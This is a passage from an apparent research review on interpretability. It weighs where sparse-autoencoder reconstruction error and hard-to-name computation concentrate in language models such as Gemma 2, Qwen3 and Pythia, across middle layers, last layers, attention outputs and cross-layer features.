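Engels and colleagues compared the two parts of the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B by training a new dictionary on each. The dictionary trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part. In an automated naming test of 1,000 latents from each dictionary, the linear part's latents scored about five percentage points higher. That difference is too small to call one part nameable and the other unnameable. Both parts also affected the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

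Tests on artificial data partly support their interpretation. When they built activations from a dictionary's own latents and added noise, their estimates closely followed the amount of noise. The method didn't work on activations built from random directions, so it may depend on how the latents are arranged.

Later work suggests that the linearly predictable part of the error depends on the dictionary's training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma Scope with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. The clinical dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. Much of what a general dictionary misses in clinical text may be specialised vocabulary, which should be fairly easy to name.

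The 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that researchers use the term "dark matter" for several quantities that cannot be compared, including unexplained variance and the error that seems to remain however wide the dictionary gets. According to the review, the origin of that error is unresolved.

Unexplained variance also seems to be a poor guide to whether latents account for behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six dictionaries at one site in Gemma 3 1B on three behaviours, pooling 1,800 prompt-level results per behaviour across the dictionaries. The correlation between unexplained variance and errors in predicting the combined effect of several latents ranged from −0.11 to 0.03. A measure based on the latents' effects did better, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.43.

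### The case for the middle layers

Several results suggest that the middle layers hold more of the computation that resists naming. Layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had the lowest simulation scores of the three layers tested, and context-binding latents occur mainly in middle layers. Engels and colleagues found that when sparsity is held fixed, the nonlinear part of the error stays about the same size as dictionaries get wider at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but shrinks somewhat at the four other layers they examined. If wider dictionaries can't reduce this error, the middle layers may contain more structure that a sparse dictionary cannot represent. But there are few dictionaries at the other layers, so the contrast is uncertain.

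Reconstruction isn't consistently worst in the middle layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries for the residual stream and MLP outputs preserve the model's performance least well at layers 2 to 4. In the clinical-record model from Sainsbury and colleagues, explained variance dips at layer 6 on one dataset, but on another the last layer is slightly lower.

Massive activations can make these curves misleading too. Let $w$ be the first principal component's share of the variance, $U_1$ the fraction of that component left unexplained, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ the fraction of everything else left unexplained. Then

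$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_1 + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

Dictionaries rebuild the first component almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{rest}}$ is close to $U_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that $w$ is 93% to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at layer 23, the last. If the reported error were 1%, a dictionary would miss about 14% to 17% of everything outside the first component at layers 3 and 12, but only about 1.1% at layer 23.

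Massive activations make early and middle layers look better reconstructed than they are, but they also make the latents with the largest effects look more arbitrary. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, only 8% of the top 50 latents recur in a second dictionary, compared with 96% at layer 23. Removing the first principal component raises the layer 12 figure to 92%, which eliminates most of the apparent difference between the layers.

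The original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries are safer than those in *Gemma Scope 2* for comparing reconstruction error across layers. Their typical error outside the first component is only 2% to 5% higher than the reported total, compared with about twice the total in *Gemma Scope 2*. None of these corrected figures measures nameability, so the main evidence for the middle layers is still the scores at layer 20 and a few dozen dense latents.

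### The case for the last layers

In Gemma 2 2B, the proportion of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. At layer 25, the counts imply roughly 105 dense latents. These account for only 0.6% of the dictionary but at least ten of the latents active on an average token.

Many of these can be described, however. Alphabet latents make up about 20% of the dense latents at layer 25, and nullspace latents about 40%. Unless the two groups overlap heavily, the taxonomy covers more than half of the dense latents there, compared with less than half overall. Latents that fit no type should therefore make up a larger share of the dense latents in earlier layers. A test that uses only activating text could give the opposite impression, because most alphabet latents would fail it. The same problem affects output latents that fire less often, which are also common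 near the end of the model.

The pattern of reconstruction error is ambiguous. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, Engels and colleagues predicted the size of the error well in most layers, but much less well in the first and last few. By their account, poor prediction could mean that less of the error consists of missing latents. But at the very start of Gemma 2 9B, the identity of the token predicts the error better than the activation does, which is hardly a sign of computation that resists naming. There is no comparable explanation for the last layers.

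Explained variance falls towards the end of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity instead of text. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a peak of about 85% at layers 3 and 4 and a low of 77% at the last of the model's 18 layers. The paper's explanation is that later representations are harder to compress with a dictionary of fixed size. It is unclear whether the same holds for language models.

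In language models, much of the increase in dense latents in the last layers comes from latents with a recognisable effect on the output. Those layers are therefore a weaker candidate for holding most of the hard-to-name computation than the increase alone suggests.

### The case for attention outputs

Attention outputs had the lowest naming scores in the largest comparison of sites, and they also ranked last in some reconstruction results. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, attention dictionaries preserve the model's performance worse than dictionaries at the other two sites. In the smaller model, attention dictionaries with 65,000 latents are also less consistent from layer to layer than those with 16,000, so widening the dictionaries doesn't solve the problem.

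This ranking is the reverse of Gemma Scope's, perhaps partly because the two studies use different measurement scales. Gemma Scope reports the increase in loss, whereas the Qwen3 study describes its measure as how much of the original performance a reconstruction recovers.

Neuronpedia's page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a loss of 2.94 for the unmodified model, 3.05 when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the residual stream, and 12.44 when the stream is ablated. The dictionary therefore adds 0.11 to the loss but recovers about 99% of the increase caused by ablation. Suppose that ablating an attention output adds only 0.10 to the loss, and its dictionary's errors add 0.01. This dictionary adds one eleventh as much loss but recovers only 90% of the increase, so which dictionary looks better depends on the measure.

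In the Qwen3 results, the hardest site also depends on the measure. In Qwen3-4B, the attention dictionaries explain a high proportion of the variance, and those for MLP outputs in intermediate layers explain the least. Yet the MLP dictionaries preserve performance better. The paper suggests that these MLPs encode more entangled features, but it doesn't test whether their latents are harder to name.

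There is better evidence that particular tokens are hard to reconstruct at this site. At layers 2, 6 and 10 of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues compared the errors of ordinary attention dictionaries with those of Lorsa, their replacement for the attention block. Both methods tended to make large errors on the same tokens, although they decompose attention differently. He and colleagues mention very rare features and nonlinear or dense components as possible causes. Rare features might well be nameable, so the shared errors don't establish that attention resists naming.

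Long context may add to the difficulty. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error for attention outputs rises over roughly the first 100 tokens of a text and then levels off. For MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that attention matters most when it has a lot of earlier text to draw on. Attention outputs could still plausibly hold most of the computation that resists naming, but the source tokens missing from the naming tests could account for much of their low score.

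### Computation spread over several layers

A feature can also be hard to name because no single layer computes all of it. Suppose three MLPs write along the same direction. The first writes 1 on contracts and prescriptions, the second on contracts and invoices, and the third on prescriptions and invoices. After the third MLP, all three kinds of document have a value of 2 along this direction, and a residual-stream latent for official paperwork would be easy to name. Dictionaries trained on the separate MLP outputs would only have latents for the three pairs, which are harder to name.

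These dictionaries could still reconstruct every MLP output exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the general point that structure across layers doesn't by itself cause a reconstruction error at any single layer. So a small error at each layer isn't evidence against this kind of spreading, and a large error isn't direct evidence for it.

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the dictionary error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B they could predict from dictionaries on the preceding residual stream, attention output and MLP output. Each predicted 6% to 10% of the total error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part. Neighbouring dictionaries can predict some of what one dictionary misses, but not most of it. Layers further away could still contribute more.

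*ReSAE* (2026) also suggests that layers share content. It trains dictionaries only on the part of an activation that a linear map from earlier layers cannot predict. These dictionaries explain less of the variance than ordinary ones, but they preserve the model's predictions better when they replace the activations at several layers at once. Their directions also duplicate one another less. This suggests that treating each layer separately wastes part of a dictionary on content carried forward from earlier layers. The results don't show that this content is hard to name, and much of it may be as simple as a token's identity.

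In the multi-layer dictionary that Lawson and colleagues trained in 2024, most activity on a given token was confined to one layer. This seems to be evidence against computation being spread across layers, but the dictionary can't show whether one block or several wrote a feature, because it was trained on the residual stream, where contributions from different blocks have already been added together.

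Dictionaries that read one layer and write to several can find such features more directly. *Gemma Scope 2* includes crosscoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to rebuild it there and at later layers. They cover four layers in each of the five Gemma 3 models, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, which predict MLP outputs at every layer. If a crosscoder or cross-layer transcoder had a clearly named latent where the separate dictionaries had several obscure ones, that would be good evidence that splitting the feature up made it obscure.

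Massive activations can also interfere with this comparison. When Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the 50 latents with the largest effects recurred in a second run. When they removed the first principal component from both inputs, 83% to 93% recurred. A crosscoder trained without this correction could therefore make computation look obscure and widely spread when it has only split one dominant direction among many latents.
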